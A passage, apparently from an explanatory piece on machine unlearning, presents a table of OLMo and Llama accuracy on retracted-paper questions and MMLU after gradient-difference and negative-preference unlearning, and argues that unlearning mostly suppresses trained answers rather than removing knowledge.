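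The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers about the retracted papers, for OLMo and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. "Gradient difference" applies the objective directly. "Negative preference" treats the old answers as responses people rejected, and here it also included questions whose answers the model should keep.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
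|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo, negative preference | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama, before unlearning | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama, negative preference | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses answers to the particular questions it trains on, which fits both results for gradient difference. With negative preference, Llama also failed on the other questions, but its MMLU score fell by almost 14 points. Its 12.8% on the other questions is probably below chance, since the example questions in the paper have only a few options each. The model may have learned to avoid the correct options, or stopped answering in a usable form, without forgetting the claims.

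Some of the questions may also be answerable without any memory of the paper. For example, a capable model could guess the claim in the computer science set that finetuning a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better in English and worse in other languages. Unlearning can't remove an answer that the model can work out again, and it couldn't remove a bakery figure that the model can estimate from the power of an oven.

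The main danger of using unlearning on an absorbed figure is that the model will change its answer to "How much electricity do a bakery's ovens use?" but still use 900 kWh when it writes an energy budget. Even if unlearning removed the figure completely, the model might make up another, whereas a correction can supply a measured one.
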